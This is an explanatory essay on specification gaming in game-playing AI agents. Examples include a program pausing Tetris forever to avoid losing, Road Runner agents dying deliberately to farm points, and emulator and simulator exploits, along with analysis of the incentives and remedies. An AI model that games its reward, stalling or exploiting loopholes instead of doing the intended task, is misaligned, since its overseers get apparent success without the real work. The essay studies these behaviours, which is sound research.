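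Playfun chose its moves by searching forward through a single game, not by reinforcement learning. The search used save states, which console players don't have. Some learning did take place, since learnfun had derived the orderings and motifs from the recording, and playfun adjusted the motifs' weights as it played. But playfun paused the game because it compared simulated futures at that moment, and no earlier defeat had taught it to expect a loss.

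### When pausing is the best move

An objective that penalises losing can make pausing even more attractive. Suppose a loss subtracts 100 points, and a player could clear n more lines before the stack reaches the top. One possible objective counts only the loss, and another also adds one point per cleared line.

| Plan | Only losing counts | Lines also count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause now | 0 | 0 |
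| Play until the game is over | −100 | n − 100 |
| Play, then pause just before the end | 0 | n |

If the agent is penalized for losing and nothing else affects its score, the best possible score is zero. It can get that score by pausing on the first piece, so it has no reason to learn to play.

If lines also count, pausing now still beats playing to the end when n is below 100. Playing first and pausing at the last moment beats both whenever n is above zero. Rewarding lines therefore gives the agent a reason to play well, but only delays the pause until there is nothing left to gain.

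The last row assumes that the agent can tell when the end is coming. Playfun can, because it can try out the next piece and go back. Now suppose an agent without save states faces a 20% chance that the next piece ends the game. If it survives, it can clear n more lines and then pause safely. Playing on is worth

0.8 × n − 0.2 × 100

which is positive only if n is greater than 25. Each piece adds four squares and each line removes ten, so a player clears about 0.4 lines per piece over a long game. The agent should therefore take the risk only if it can expect to last for more than about 60 further pieces.

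One way to discourage the pause is to remove the penalty for losing. Under the second objective, playing to the end would then score n, the same as pausing just before it. Another way is to deduct points for paused time. At 0.01 points per ten frames, the deduction exceeds the 100-point penalty after about 28 minutes. But an agent that plans only 800 frames ahead, as playfun does, would count a deduction of just 0.8 points and stay paused.

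Playfun's objective differed from both of those in the table. It had no fixed penalty for losing, and if the counters kept running, it rewarded the program for staying paused.

### Even a perfect player may have to lose

Pausing looks even better if only losing counts and there is no time limit, because even a perfect player eventually loses an idealised game of Tetris. Different people established the two parts of this result.

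In *Can you win at TETRIS?*, Brzustowski (1992) treated the machine as an adversary and defined winning as being able to play forever. He found winning strategies for some subsets of the seven pieces and proved that none exists for others. The difficult pieces are the S and the Z, which are mirror-image zigzags. A machine that responds to the player's moves can force a loss by choosing which of these two pieces to deal.

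In an ordinary game, the choice of pieces doesn't depend on the board, so Brzustowski's result doesn't settle what happens with random pieces. Heidi Burgiel later settled that question. *A Closer Look at Tetris* (Tsuruda, 2010) sets out the argument, which starts with alternating S and Z pieces and a well divided into five lanes, each two columns wide.

1. The player can keep S pieces and Z pieces in separate lanes for a while, but within 240 pieces has to put one kind on top of the other. This leaves a hole.
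2. Only a piece lying flat, or standing across two lanes, can fill such a hole. The player can make at most 120 moves of these kinds without losing, and each fills at most two holes, so the player can fill at most 240 holes.
3. The board can hold at most 50 unfilled holes, which limits the whole game to 290.
4. With at most 240 pieces per hole, the game lasts no longer than 240 × 290 = 69,600 pieces.

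A similar argument works from any starting position, with a longer run of about 127,000 pieces. If the pieces are truly random and the game never stops, every finite sequence, including this one, will eventually appear with probability 1, so the player will lose with probability 1.

Murphy's program filled the well through bad stacking, long before any fatal sequence could have mattered. Gehnen and Venier (2024), in *Tetris Is Not Competitive*, have since reduced the number of pieces needed to force a loss on an empty standard board to 435, but the chance that a particular sequence of 435 random pieces comes next is one in 7^435, a number with 368 digits. At 40 pieces a minute, which Tsuruda considers fairly quick play, a five-minute episode has room for only 200 pieces. With that time limit, a good player can avoid losing without pausing.

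The result may also not hold for Tetris as people play it. Some commercial versions deal the seven pieces in shuffled sets, and Gehnen and Venier note that a player can survive forever in some of these. In *Are we bound to loose?*, a thread on a forum for Tetris players, one user points out that software generates its "random" pieces from a sequence that eventually repeats. If that sequence doesn't contain the fatal run of pieces, the player will never face it.

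### Taking away the start button

The simplest way to prevent the pause is to remove the start button from the agent's controls. The Atari agents described earlier could not pause, since their 18 actions cover only the joystick and its button. Murphy was reluctant to remove start. He found it annoying among the motifs, but wrote that he did not "feel good about simply blacklisting it". He wanted a method that worked on any game without special treatment.

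In *Learnfun & Playfun* (2013), his instructions for users, Tom 7 suggests the milder remedy of editing the beginning of the recording so that Start appears for only one frame. He adds that some might consider this cheating and leaves the choice to the user.

Without the pause button, the Tetris run would have ended in an ordinary game over, and the final screen would have made the program's poor play obvious. The program would hardly have played better, since the orderings would still have rewarded it for placing pieces quickly. Tom 7 makes a similar point when he writes that a program that pauses a lot "probably has no idea what it's doing, anyway".

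Banning the start button would also have drawbacks. The program needs it to get through the menus in Tetris, so someone would have to enter those presses for it. In Bubble Bobble, the program would have lost the extra search time it gained by pausing. The pauses probably helped it reach the fifth level, although Murphy's own recording stopped at the beginning of the fourth.

Editing start out of the recording might not remove the button completely. To escape dead ends, playfun sometimes swaps every button in a future for its opposite, and Murphy treats start and select as opposites. If the person pressed select during the recording, a swap could bring start back.

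Another approach is to stop rewarding the passage of time. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a 2013 thread on a tool-assisted speedrunning forum, Patashu proposed that the program gradually reduce the weight of any value that rises regardless of how well the program plays. Patashu also noted that such a counter might stop while the character is dying, which would make it one of the few bytes that signal danger. Learnfun could not discover this from a short recording with few or no deaths.

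Murphy suggested letting playfun skip a turn, so that it could replace bad futures without advancing the game. This would give it the extra search time it had gained by pausing in Bubble Bobble, without any counter rising in the meantime. It would still need a limit on consecutive skips, because otherwise it could freeze Tetris forever without pressing start.

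## A scoring rule: dying in Road Runner to repeat the first level

Removing a button can stop an agent from pausing Tetris, but not from dying in Road Runner, where it can lose a life by standing still. Atari released the 2600 version of this arcade game in 1989. The player controls a bird that a coyote chases left along a desert road. According to the Farama Foundation, the bird starts with three lives and can lose one to the coyote, a truck, a land mine, a cliff or a falling rock. The foundation does not list finishing a level or staying alive among the ways to earn points.

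In other versions of the game, the bird grows faint if it doesn't eat. On the Atari 2600 it can ignore the seed and eat only for points, according to the games database MobyGames. That isn't quite the whole story, because seed also stops the coyote when he puts on roller skates. Lobsterzelda (2019), in *Submission #6424*, explains this in notes to a tool-assisted speedrun, a fast playthrough that someone prepares frame by frame in an emulator. The notes also describe the levels:

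- Level 1 is a tutorial. The coyote never catches a bird that keeps running left.
- Level 2 has land mines and pits to jump over, but the coyote still can't catch a bird that keeps running.
- Level 3 brings in the roller skates, and level 4 has a narrow road, guns and a rocket.
- Level 6 has falling rocks, and the other levels up to the eighth are variations on earlier ones.

After level 8 the game restarts from the beginning, except that a copy of level 5 replaces level 1. Level 1, the easiest, therefore comes up only once per game, and a player can repeat it only by losing a life there.

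### How dying earns points

*Trial without Error*, by William Saunders and three colleagues, tested whether a person could keep an agent from ever making certain mistakes, even during training. Researchers don't normally mind if an Atari agent dies millions of times while it learns, but Saunders and his colleagues counted any death on level 1 of Road Runner as a catastrophe. This seemed reasonable because a player can avoid the coyote on that level by running away.

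The agents learned to die there anyway, because repeating part of level 1 earned them more than level 2 would. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to how long it takes to master level 2. They don't explain why the death has to come at a precise moment. Presumably an agent that dies too early misses points it could still have collected, and one that dies too late is already on level 2 and can't go back.

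The Road Runner agent gets its extra points from a rule that works as written, like the reappearing pearls in the diving game. Many games send the player back a little way after a lost life, and people mostly find the repetition a nuisance. In Q*bert the agent also lost lives before its very high scores, but those points came from a bug.

The agent kills itself at the end of level 1 because repeating the level earns it more points, not "to avoid losing in level 2", as a common retelling has it. Its reward comes from points, so losing carries no penalty in itself, and a deliberate death brings the end of the game closer. Even if level 2 were perfectly safe, the agent would do better by dying on level 1 first if level 2 had nothing to eat. It would do better to go straight to level 2 if that level were full of seed, even if it were deadly.

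### What a spent life costs

The point values in this example are invented. Level 1 is worth 1,200 points. If the Road Runner dies just before the end of the level, it returns to the halfway mark and can collect the 600 points of the second half again. Beyond level 1, the agent earns an average of m points per life.

If the agent deliberately dies k times on level 1, where k is 0, 1 or 2, it has 3 − k lives left for the rest of the game. Its score is

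1,200 + 600k + m(3 − k)

so each deliberate death changes the score by 600 − m. The agent gains a replay and gives up whatever that life would have earned later. It has no reason to die a third time on level 1, because the game would end without a replay.

| Deliberate deaths on level 1 | Score if m = 200 | Score if m = 1,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,800 | 5,700 |
| 1 | 2,200 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2,600 | 3,900 |

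An agent that dies soon after reaching level 2 might have an m of 200. Spending two lives on replays then adds 800 points. Once the agent can earn 1,500 points with each life on level 2, the same two deaths reduce its final score by 1,800 points.

Mastering level 2 is not always enough to make deliberate deaths on level 1 a bad idea, though. Suppose the agent can now get through level 2 without losing a life, for 1,500 points, but then earns only 300 points per life on level 3. With no deliberate deaths, it scores 1,200 + 1,500 + 3 × 300 = 3,600. With two, it scores 1,200 + 1,200 + 1,500 + 300 = 4,200. Each deliberate death adds 600 points on level 1 and uses up a life that would have earned only 300 on level 3. Dying on level 1 lowers the score only if an extra life would earn more than 600 points on the level where the agent keeps dying.

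### Why a learner may not notice the cost

Saunders and colleagues trained their Road Runner agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7% of its value. At the usual four frames per step, 500 steps take 33 seconds. Lobsterzelda needed about 50 seconds per level with a speedrunner's tools, so an agent near the end of level 1 gives almost no weight to points near the end of level 2.

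Suppose the skilled agent from the table, with m = 1,500, receives each sum of points all at once. The replay gives it 600 points after 100 steps. The life it uses for the replay would have earned 1,500 points, but not for another 500 steps.

- Replay: 600 × 0.99^100 ≈ 220
- Later use of the life: 1,500 × 0.99^500 ≈ 10

The death lowers the game score by 900 points, but by this calculation it raises the discounted sum by about 210.

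Replaying level 1 also delays the points the agent could earn on level 2 with its current life. If level 2 yields points faster than the replay from the start, a discounting agent should go straight there. With γ at 0.99, the first 300 steps account for 95% of the discounted value of a steady stream of points, so the agent is mostly comparing what it would earn in the next 20 seconds under each choice. It can keep choosing the replay if level 2 yields few points at first and many only later.

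### Optimal play or a dead end

The term "score exploit" comes from research on how agents explore. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) sorted Atari games by how hard they are to explore. In the easy games, an agent can find a high-scoring policy by trying small variations on what it already does, such as occasionally pressing a random button. Such an agent finds a score exploit in eight of these games: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up 'n Down.

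They present this as a rough classification and don't describe the exploit in each game. For Kangaroo, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* describes what is probably the exploit: an agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next. Games missing from the list may also have exploits. Q*bert appears among the games that are hard to explore, and two years later an evolution strategy found two exploits in it, the blinking pyramid and the Coily trick.

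Bellemare and colleagues write that score exploits lead to behaviour that is optimal by the standards of the Arcade Learning Environment but uninteresting to humans. Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner exploit a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile if both refer to the game score.

A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher under the environment's rules. A local optimum only has to beat similar policies, and an agent is stuck in one if some quite different policy would score higher. The agent with m = 200 in the example fits that description. It loses 400 points each time it spends a life on level 2 instead of replaying level 1, but it can't get good at level 2 without playing it. The exploit also reduces its practice on level 2 from three lives per game to one.

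Both descriptions can be true if they refer to different quantities. Dying might be the best way to increase a discounted sum of rewards but far from the best way to increase the score. "Optimal" might also be a loose way of saying that the environment counts only points, however the agent gets them. Bellemare and colleagues probably meant it in this loose sense, since they were describing eight games at once and offered no proof for any of them.

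The paper's own results cast doubt on the literal reading for Road Runner. Its agents were trained with A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which several copies of the agent play at the same time. The standard version averaged 36,934 points. A version with an added reward for seeing unfamiliar screens averaged 49,030 in the same environment, so the standard agent's play was not optimal, whether or not it used the exploit. The speedrun also shows that a player can get through sixteen levels, though doing it that fast took frame-by-frame preparation.

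A perfect player might still die on purpose. At about 50 seconds per level, a five-minute episode has room for six levels, and lives left over at the time limit add nothing to the score. If the end of level 1 yields more points per second than the later levels, a perfect player should use its two spare lives to repeat that part. To settle this, someone would have to count the points available on each stretch of road. Until then, a local optimum is the better-supported description of the agents' behavior, because Saunders and colleagues, who observed it, explain that level 2 takes a long time to learn.

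An agent can also get stuck in a plainly suboptimal loop. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* describes an agent in Bank Heist that learned that a bonus reappears whenever the agent changes level. It collected the same bonus until time ran out and failed to reach a good score.

### Ending the episode at each death

To learn to die for a replay, the agent has to connect the death with the points that follow. A common way to estimate the value of an action is

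r + γV(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and V(s′) is the discounted reward the agent expects from there on. After a death near the end of level 1, s′ is the start of the replay and V(s′) is high. If training ends the episode at each lost life, the second term becomes zero and the death is worth nothing.

Training can treat each life as a separate episode without restarting the game, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Space Invaders agent. In Road Runner, the bird would still repeat the same stretch and collect the seed, but the agent would not learn to credit those points to the death.

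This should remove the incentive, but the published Road Runner scores can't show whether it does. Bellemare and colleagues report average scores under two settings, here with Deep Q-Networks for comparison:

| Algorithm | Episode continues after a death, some actions repeated at random | Episode ends at each death, no random repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A3C | 36,934 | 41,059 |
| A3C with exploration reward | 49,030 | 50,646 |
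| Deep Q-Networks | 31,614 | 24,933 |

Two things change between the columns, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the treatment of lives. In the random setting, the environment has a one-in-four chance at each frame of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the old one, which alone could make a precisely timed death harder. The paper's table and text also assign one Montezuma's Revenge score to different settings, which casts some doubt on the column labels. We also can't tell from an average score where the birds died.

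Bellemare and colleagues found that ending episodes when the agent lost a life helped in some games but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge. They report that A3C with the exploration reward averaged 1,127 points there when episodes continued after a death and 143 when they did not, with random repeats in both cases. They point out that in most games, losing a life is very different from starting a new game.

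### Penalties and clipped rewards

Another remedy is to subtract points for each death. In the example with m = 200, the agent gains 400 points by dying, so any penalty above 400 makes dying a net loss. An agent that discounts future points may need a smaller penalty, because the penalty comes immediately and the points from the replay come later.

Saunders and colleagues went much further in one experiment. A person first blocked the agent's dangerous moves for several hours. The agent was then free to die on level 1, but the penalty for each death was 15,000 more than the best return any of their agents had achieved without supervision, so replaying the level could not make up for it. The agent died far less often than one with no supervision, but its death rate didn't appear to be falling toward zero.

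The remaining deaths are not evidence that replaying the level still earned the agent more reward. The researchers mention that the Road Runner agent sometimes got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly, which greatly reduced its reward. They looked for the cause in Pong, where they had forbidden the agent to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. An agent that had mastered the game still tried the forbidden move in about 1 episode in 100. The rate fell to about 3 in 1,000 when they stopped the agent from learning any further, and to zero when they also made it always choose its preferred action. Making it choose its preferred action while it kept learning did not help.

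The researchers attribute this to forgetting. Once the agent learns to avoid a mistake, it stops receiving the penalty, and training on other situations gradually overwrites what it learned. In Pong, the only game where they tested for this, the probability of the forbidden move at times rose from one in a billion to 0.3. The same may have happened in Road Runner.

They also trained a classifier to block moves that would lead to a death on level 1, which made these deaths much rarer but did not end them.

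Clipping rewards to plus or minus one doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because it can make the replay more or less attractive. Suppose the second half of level 1 has six seeds worth 100 points each, and a life on level 2 lets the agent destroy the coyote three times for 500 points each. Level 2 is worth 900 more points, but with clipped rewards the replay earns six and level 2 earns only three. If level 2 instead had many seeds worth few points each, clipping would favour level 2.

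Clipping can greatly change the best way to play a game. In Bowling, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300. Clipping reduces that to 1, so the agent gets more reward by knocking the pins down one at a time.

In *Trial without Error*, the researchers didn't clip the Road Runner agent's rewards but divided them by 100, which makes them easier to learn from without changing which play is best. Bellemare and colleagues, who clipped rewards for their A3C agents, also list Road Runner among the games with a score exploit, though they don't say which agent found it. The exploit therefore probably appears with or without clipping.

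Clipping also limits penalties. If no single reward can be below minus one, the penalty for a death can't exceed what the agent could earn afterwards. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues could not make the penalty large enough to outweigh everything else because their agent trained on clipped rewards.

### Losing on purpose in Pokémon

In 2025, language models began to lose deliberately in the early Pokémon games, where the player explores a world with a small team of creatures that fight. When all of them faint, the player "blacks out", loses half of his money and wakes up at a Pokémon Center, where the creatures recover. Because the game continues after a defeat, losing on purpose is an easy way to travel back to the Center.

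The best-documented case involves Claude 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, playing Pokémon Red on a public stream. As justismills explains in *The blackout strategy*, Claude received a picture of the screen and some values from the game's memory, wrote out its reasoning and then chose a button. It could keep only its recent actions in view, so it stored summaries and plans in files and reread them later.

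Mt. Moon is a cave on the way to Cerulean City. Claude blacked out there and woke up at the last Pokémon Center it had visited, which was on the near side of the cave. It concluded that it had come out on the far side. The mistake then grew in stages:

1. Claude added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achievements.
2. A second component of the system, whose job was to criticise Claude's play, agreed that it had passed the cave.
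3. Whenever Claude found itself in Mt. Moon again, it took this as a sign that it had gone backwards.
4. It wrote a file named "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and let its whole team faint in order to get out.

By the time of the article, Claude had done this at least eight times in a row. After each blackout it looked for a road to Cerulean City that didn't exist, then wandered back into the cave. Claude took almost three days to get through the cave. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* also reports that Claude wrongly believed it had made it through after reappearing at a nearby Pokémon Center.

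Google's report on its language model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the same strategy in Pokémon Blue. Gemini sometimes made its team faint instead of trying to leave a place on foot. The report attributes this to "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into the model's goals and summaries and takes a long time to remove. Fainting loses the player half of their money, and the game has cheaper ways out of a cave, such as an item called Escape Rope, so the strategy may be wasteful even for a player who only wants to leave.

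Claude's blackouts look similar to the Road Runner agent's deaths, because in both cases a player loses deliberately so that the game will put it back somewhere safer. The Road Runner agent had learned from many games that dying brought more reward, which was correct, and it held no belief about levels that could have been false. Claude, however, was following a written plan based on a mistake about where the Pokémon Center was. The blackouts brought it no closer to Cerulean City, so they were not an exploit in the sense of gaining something from a rule.

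justismills compares Claude's situation to a local maximum, a close relative of the local optimum in *Trial without Error*. The comparison works only loosely, because Claude was not adjusting its play to increase a score. What kept it going was that each blackout seemed to confirm the plan. It woke up at the Pokémon Center, which according to its notes lay beyond the cave, and counted that as a success.

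A penalty for fainting would not have helped Claude work out which side of the mountain it was on, but correcting one line in its notes might have been enough. The Road Runner agent had no notes to correct, so changing its behaviour meant changing the rewards or getting it past the difficult early stage of level 2.

Later models have had less trouble with the cave. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, a December 2025 post, that model passed Mt. Moon fairly easily and noticed sooner when it was repeating itself, though one false note could still delay it for days. A later Claude model finished the game in 2026. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, it was lucky that none of Claude's Pokemon ever learned Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. The post's author believes that using Dig in the last cave, Victory Road, would have wiped out all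 progress there.

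## The game itself and the simulator

Claude's blackouts gained it nothing, but the Q*bert and Road Runner agents did collect the points that their training rewarded, and Murphy's program did keep its Tetris game from ending. Many other surprising results come from simulators, which are programs that imitate something outside the computer, such as an aircraft or a body in water. One argument holds that exploiting a game is a different matter:

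1. A simulator stands for something else.
2. An exploit of the simulator fails when someone carries it over to that other thing.
3. A game stands for nothing beyond itself.
4. An exploit of a game therefore really does achieve the score.

The argument is only about whether the result is genuine. A genuine result can still break an agreement between players.

### Exploits that fail outside the simulator

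In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design software that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting much stress on the hook, the cable or the pilot. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, he expected the search to take many generations. Instead it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no error in the search program, so he suspected the physics simulator.

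The simulator calculated the force on the aircraft when the hook caught the cable, and a force too large for the computer to store could roll over to zero. As an invented example, suppose the simulator stored the force in two bytes, which hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. It would record a force of 65,000 correctly and the controller would get a terrible score, but it would record 65,536 as zero and the controller would get a perfect score. On a real carrier, a force that large would presumably wreck the aircraft.

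Karl Sims, another co-author, ran into a similar problem in the 1990s when he evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances the world in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The resulting errors are small for slow motion but grow as the motion gets faster.

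A weight on a spring shows why. Let x be its position, v its velocity, ω (omega) a number that says how fast it swings, and h the length of a time step. One step of Euler's method gives

x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into this expression gives

v_new² + ω²x_new² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²)

The simulated spring gains energy at every step, whereas a real spring without friction would keep the same energy. If hω is 0.01, the gain is about 6.5% per full swing. If the weight swings fifty times as fast, so that hω is 0.5, its energy grows more than sixteenfold per swing. A swimming creature is more complicated than a spring, but the same kind of error would reward it for twitching by giving it energy that real water would not.

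Not every exploit found in a simulator depends on bad physics, though. When Sims rewarded creatures on land for their average speed over ten simulated seconds, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. This exploit would carry over quite well to the real world, because the simulator had gravity right and the flaw was in how Sims measured walking. The second step of the argument should therefore say that an exploit fails outside the simulator only if it depends on a difference between the simulator and the thing it imitates.

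Ordinary skill can also fail to carry over. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that watches a small screen through a camera and moves a real Atari joystick. They trained policies on six games for six hours each, then tried them on a second robot built to the same design. The policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the second robot moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The policies had exploited no bug; they had adapted to the timing of the first robot. A failure to carry over shows that the play depended on something that changed, but that thing may not have been a flaw.

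### What a game can stand for

The claim that a game stands for nothing beyond itself is harder to defend, because it depends on how people use the game. The same flight program can be a game at home and a simulator in a pilot school. If Feldt had sold his braking program as an arcade game with points for gentle landings, exploiting the overflow would have been an effective way to get a high score.

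One objection is that a port stands in for the arcade original. The Atari 2600 version of Q*bert clearly imitates the arcade game, but imperfectly. According to Arcade History, its pyramid has six rows instead of seven, and three of the arcade game's creatures, Ugg, Wrong Way and Slick, are missing. The port also gives no points for changing a cube to an intermediate colour, which earns 15 points in the arcade game. Anyone who used the port to predict what works in an arcade would be using it as a simulator, and the blinking pyramid would probably mislead them, given the doubts Warren Davis expressed to the BBC.

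This objection applies to a headline about an AI breaking the arcade game, but not to the researchers' claim, which was about the Atari 2600 game. Parker Brothers sold that game as a product in its own right, and a score in it is meaningful even without the arcade version.

A second objection is that a score measures skill. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets trapped above it and removes many bricks quickly. DeepMind's researchers had speculated that a high-scoring agent was learning to do this. Foley and colleagues tested the idea with two agents they trained on their rewritten version of Breakout. The agents averaged 407 and 777 points out of a possible 864.

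The researchers gave each agent boards with a tunnel that was one brick short of complete, and measured how long the agent took to remove that brick. One agent tended to hit the ball to the right side of the screen and the other to the centre column, regardless of where the tunnel was. The agents had earned their points without the skill an observer might have attributed to them.

The test shows that a score is weak evidence of a particular skill, though it doesn't show what DeepMind's agent had learned, since Foley and colleagues trained theirs with a different algorithm. The objection therefore holds against anyone who infers the skill from the score alone. But these agents used no bug, so the problem is not limited to exploits, and it gives no reason to doubt that they scored the points.

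### Memorising a game that never varies

The most serious objection is that researchers use performance in games as a proxy for general ability. Bellemare and colleagues chose Atari games for this purpose. Foley and colleagues accept that an agent may fit a game to any degree if it will only ever play that game, but argue that claims about its general abilities need further tests. Exploiting a bug in Q*bert doesn't help with other problems, so points earned that way aren't evidence that the agent could solve them.

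An agent can also score well without exploiting any bug in the game, because an emulated game always starts in the same state and the same actions always produce the same result. Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called the Brute, which records the action sequences it has tried and the score each one earned. It needs to try a sequence only once to learn its score. The Brute then repeats the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action in case that leads to a higher score. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

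John Carmack, a founder of the game company id Software who co-wrote *Physical Atari*, discusses deterministic environments in *UpperBound 25 talk notes*. He writes that an agent in such an environment can learn from only the history of its own actions, without seeing the screen, but that the slightest noise makes this agent useless.

Machado and colleagues therefore recommend "sticky actions", the random repeats of the previous action used in the Road Runner comparison. With a one-in-four chance of a repeat at each frame, a memorised plan that needs ten changes of action, each on its exact frame, works with probability 0.75^10, or about 5.6%. With fifty changes, the probability is less than one in a million. An agent that watches the screen can adjust when an action is delayed, and 99.6% of new actions take effect within four frames.

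The table shows average scores for the Brute and for Deep Q-Networks, which learn to respond to the picture.

| Game | Brute, no random repeats | Brute, sticky actions | Deep Q-Networks, no random repeats | Deep Q-Networks, sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
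| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without random repeats, the Brute scored about twice as high as Deep Q-Networks in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it lost about 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while the scores of Deep Q-Networks hardly changed.

Simpler remedies are less effective. Starting each game after a random number of idle frames varies only the starting point. The rest of the game is still predictable, and Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but it can also push Q*bert off the pyramid through no fault of the agent. With sticky actions, the agent can reduce this risk by releasing the joystick before Q*bert lands on an edge, since the old action will probably have stopped by then. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this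 kind of research, turned sticky actions on by default. In its tests, they usually lowered scores, but the better of two learning agents stayed ahead.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should be allowed to use determinism during training. The algorithm in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) first solves a deterministic version of the game. It stores promising states, returns to them exactly and explores from there. A second phase then trains a network to imitate the best solutions under random disturbances. The resulting policy averaged 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific information. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this legitimate because the final test includes randomness. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* instead recommends the same random conditions for training and testing, arguing that this is closer to realistic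 tasks.

A method that needs exact repetition in training may still be useful if the eventual task comes with a simulator to practise in, as robot makers often have. An agent that has to learn in the real world can't return to a saved moment to repeat it exactly.

The objection about general ability therefore holds against anyone who treats a score as evidence about other tasks. But the Brute did score 6,909 in Asterix, and the original argument still holds if its conclusion is only about the score, not what the score is supposed to measure.

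### The original-console test

Even this limited conclusion may not hold, because the emulator is itself a simulator of a console. An exploit that depends on a flaw in the emulator will fail on the console, just as Feldt's controllers would have failed on a carrier. To test for this, one can enter the same button presses on the same frames on the original console, with an unmodified cartridge, and check whether they have the same effect.

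The test depends only on the button presses, not on how the agent found them or whether a human could enter them quickly enough. Murphy's program needed save states to choose its moves in Tetris, but a person or a machine could still enter those moves on a controller.

A game played on new hardware may still run in an emulator, so the hardware isn't necessarily a substitute for the original. Carmack's notes describe an agent playing on an Atari 2600+, a recent console that emulates the old games. The robot in *Physical Atari* moves a real joystick, but the game runs in the Arcade Learning Environment on a small computer. Javed and colleagues measured the robot's average delays at between 123 and 165 milliseconds, depending on the movement. These averages differ by up to 42 milliseconds, or about two and a half frames, so the robot could not reliably reproduce a sequence that has to be exact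 to the frame.

People have often blamed the emulator for a bug before anyone tested the game on a console. Some players blamed it for the blinking pyramid in Q*bert, until one of them triggered the blinking on his own console. OpenAI also blamed the emulator, without a console test, for a bug in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player searches an underground maze for keys and treasure.

OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (July 4, 2018) describes an agent that learned from one recording of a person playing. At first the agent started each game near the end of the recording. The starting point moved back a little whenever the agent matched the person's score for the remaining part in at least 20% of its tries, until the agent was playing the whole game. It scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

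At one point the agent also used a key that had reappeared, which does not happen in the recording. On the page for the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, OpenAI attributed this to "a flaw in the emulator". That December, Salimans and Chen (2018) discussed the same moment of the video in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, but called the key's return "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explained that enough time had passed for the key to come back.

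Salimans and Chen don't say why the explanation changed, and they don't report a test on a console. The later explanation is still more credible, because it gives a specific cause and because *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* also describes a key that returns after a while. That agreement isn't conclusive, since the same emulator error could affect everyone who uses the emulator. If the later explanation is right, the agent used an ordinary rule of the game, much like the reappearing pearls in the diving example.

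The agent depended heavily on the emulator's regularity. With sticky actions, its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000. Some of that drop may have occurred because the game became harder, not because the agent had memorised it, since Salimans and Chen observed informally that such disturbances also lower human players' scores, though by less.

### Endless games and negative millions

The cause of another oddity is still unknown. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* removed the time limit on episodes, and some games never ended. This happened consistently in the tank game BattleZone and less often in Yar's Revenge. More than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. The paper attributes this to a bug in the emulator but doesn't mention trying a cartridge.

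A player had noticed something similar in BattleZone on an AtGames Flashback, a modern machine for old Atari games. In LS650's thread about Q*bert, the user Atariboy recalled that his game continued after his last life, with nothing able to damage his tank. Because he could still score points, this may have been a different fault. He too suspected faulty emulation. But if both machines were emulating the same ROM, we can't tell from the two sightings whether the fault was in the emulators or in the game.

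The agents received no reward in these endless games. The researchers found the games by chance and now end an episode after five minutes without a reward. An agent penalized for losing, however, would have the same incentive to keep a game from ending as it would to pause Tetris.

The score counter in Asterix rolls over at a million points, and presumably would on a console as well, but the large negative reward that spoiled the Asterix scores comes from the environment, which subtracts the old score from the new one. If the score is 999,900 and the agent earns 200 points, the counter shows 100 and the environment reports a reward of 100 − 999,900 = −999,800. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports the same problem in Video Pinball and Defender. The researchers suggest ignoring any reward below −1,000, because none of the 61 games they tested has a genuine penalty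 that large.

### Applying the test

Machado and colleagues point out that the original Atari console had no source of randomness. A memorised sequence should therefore pass the test if the console starts in exactly the same state and a device presses the buttons on exactly the right frames. It is not known whether these conditions can be met in practice.

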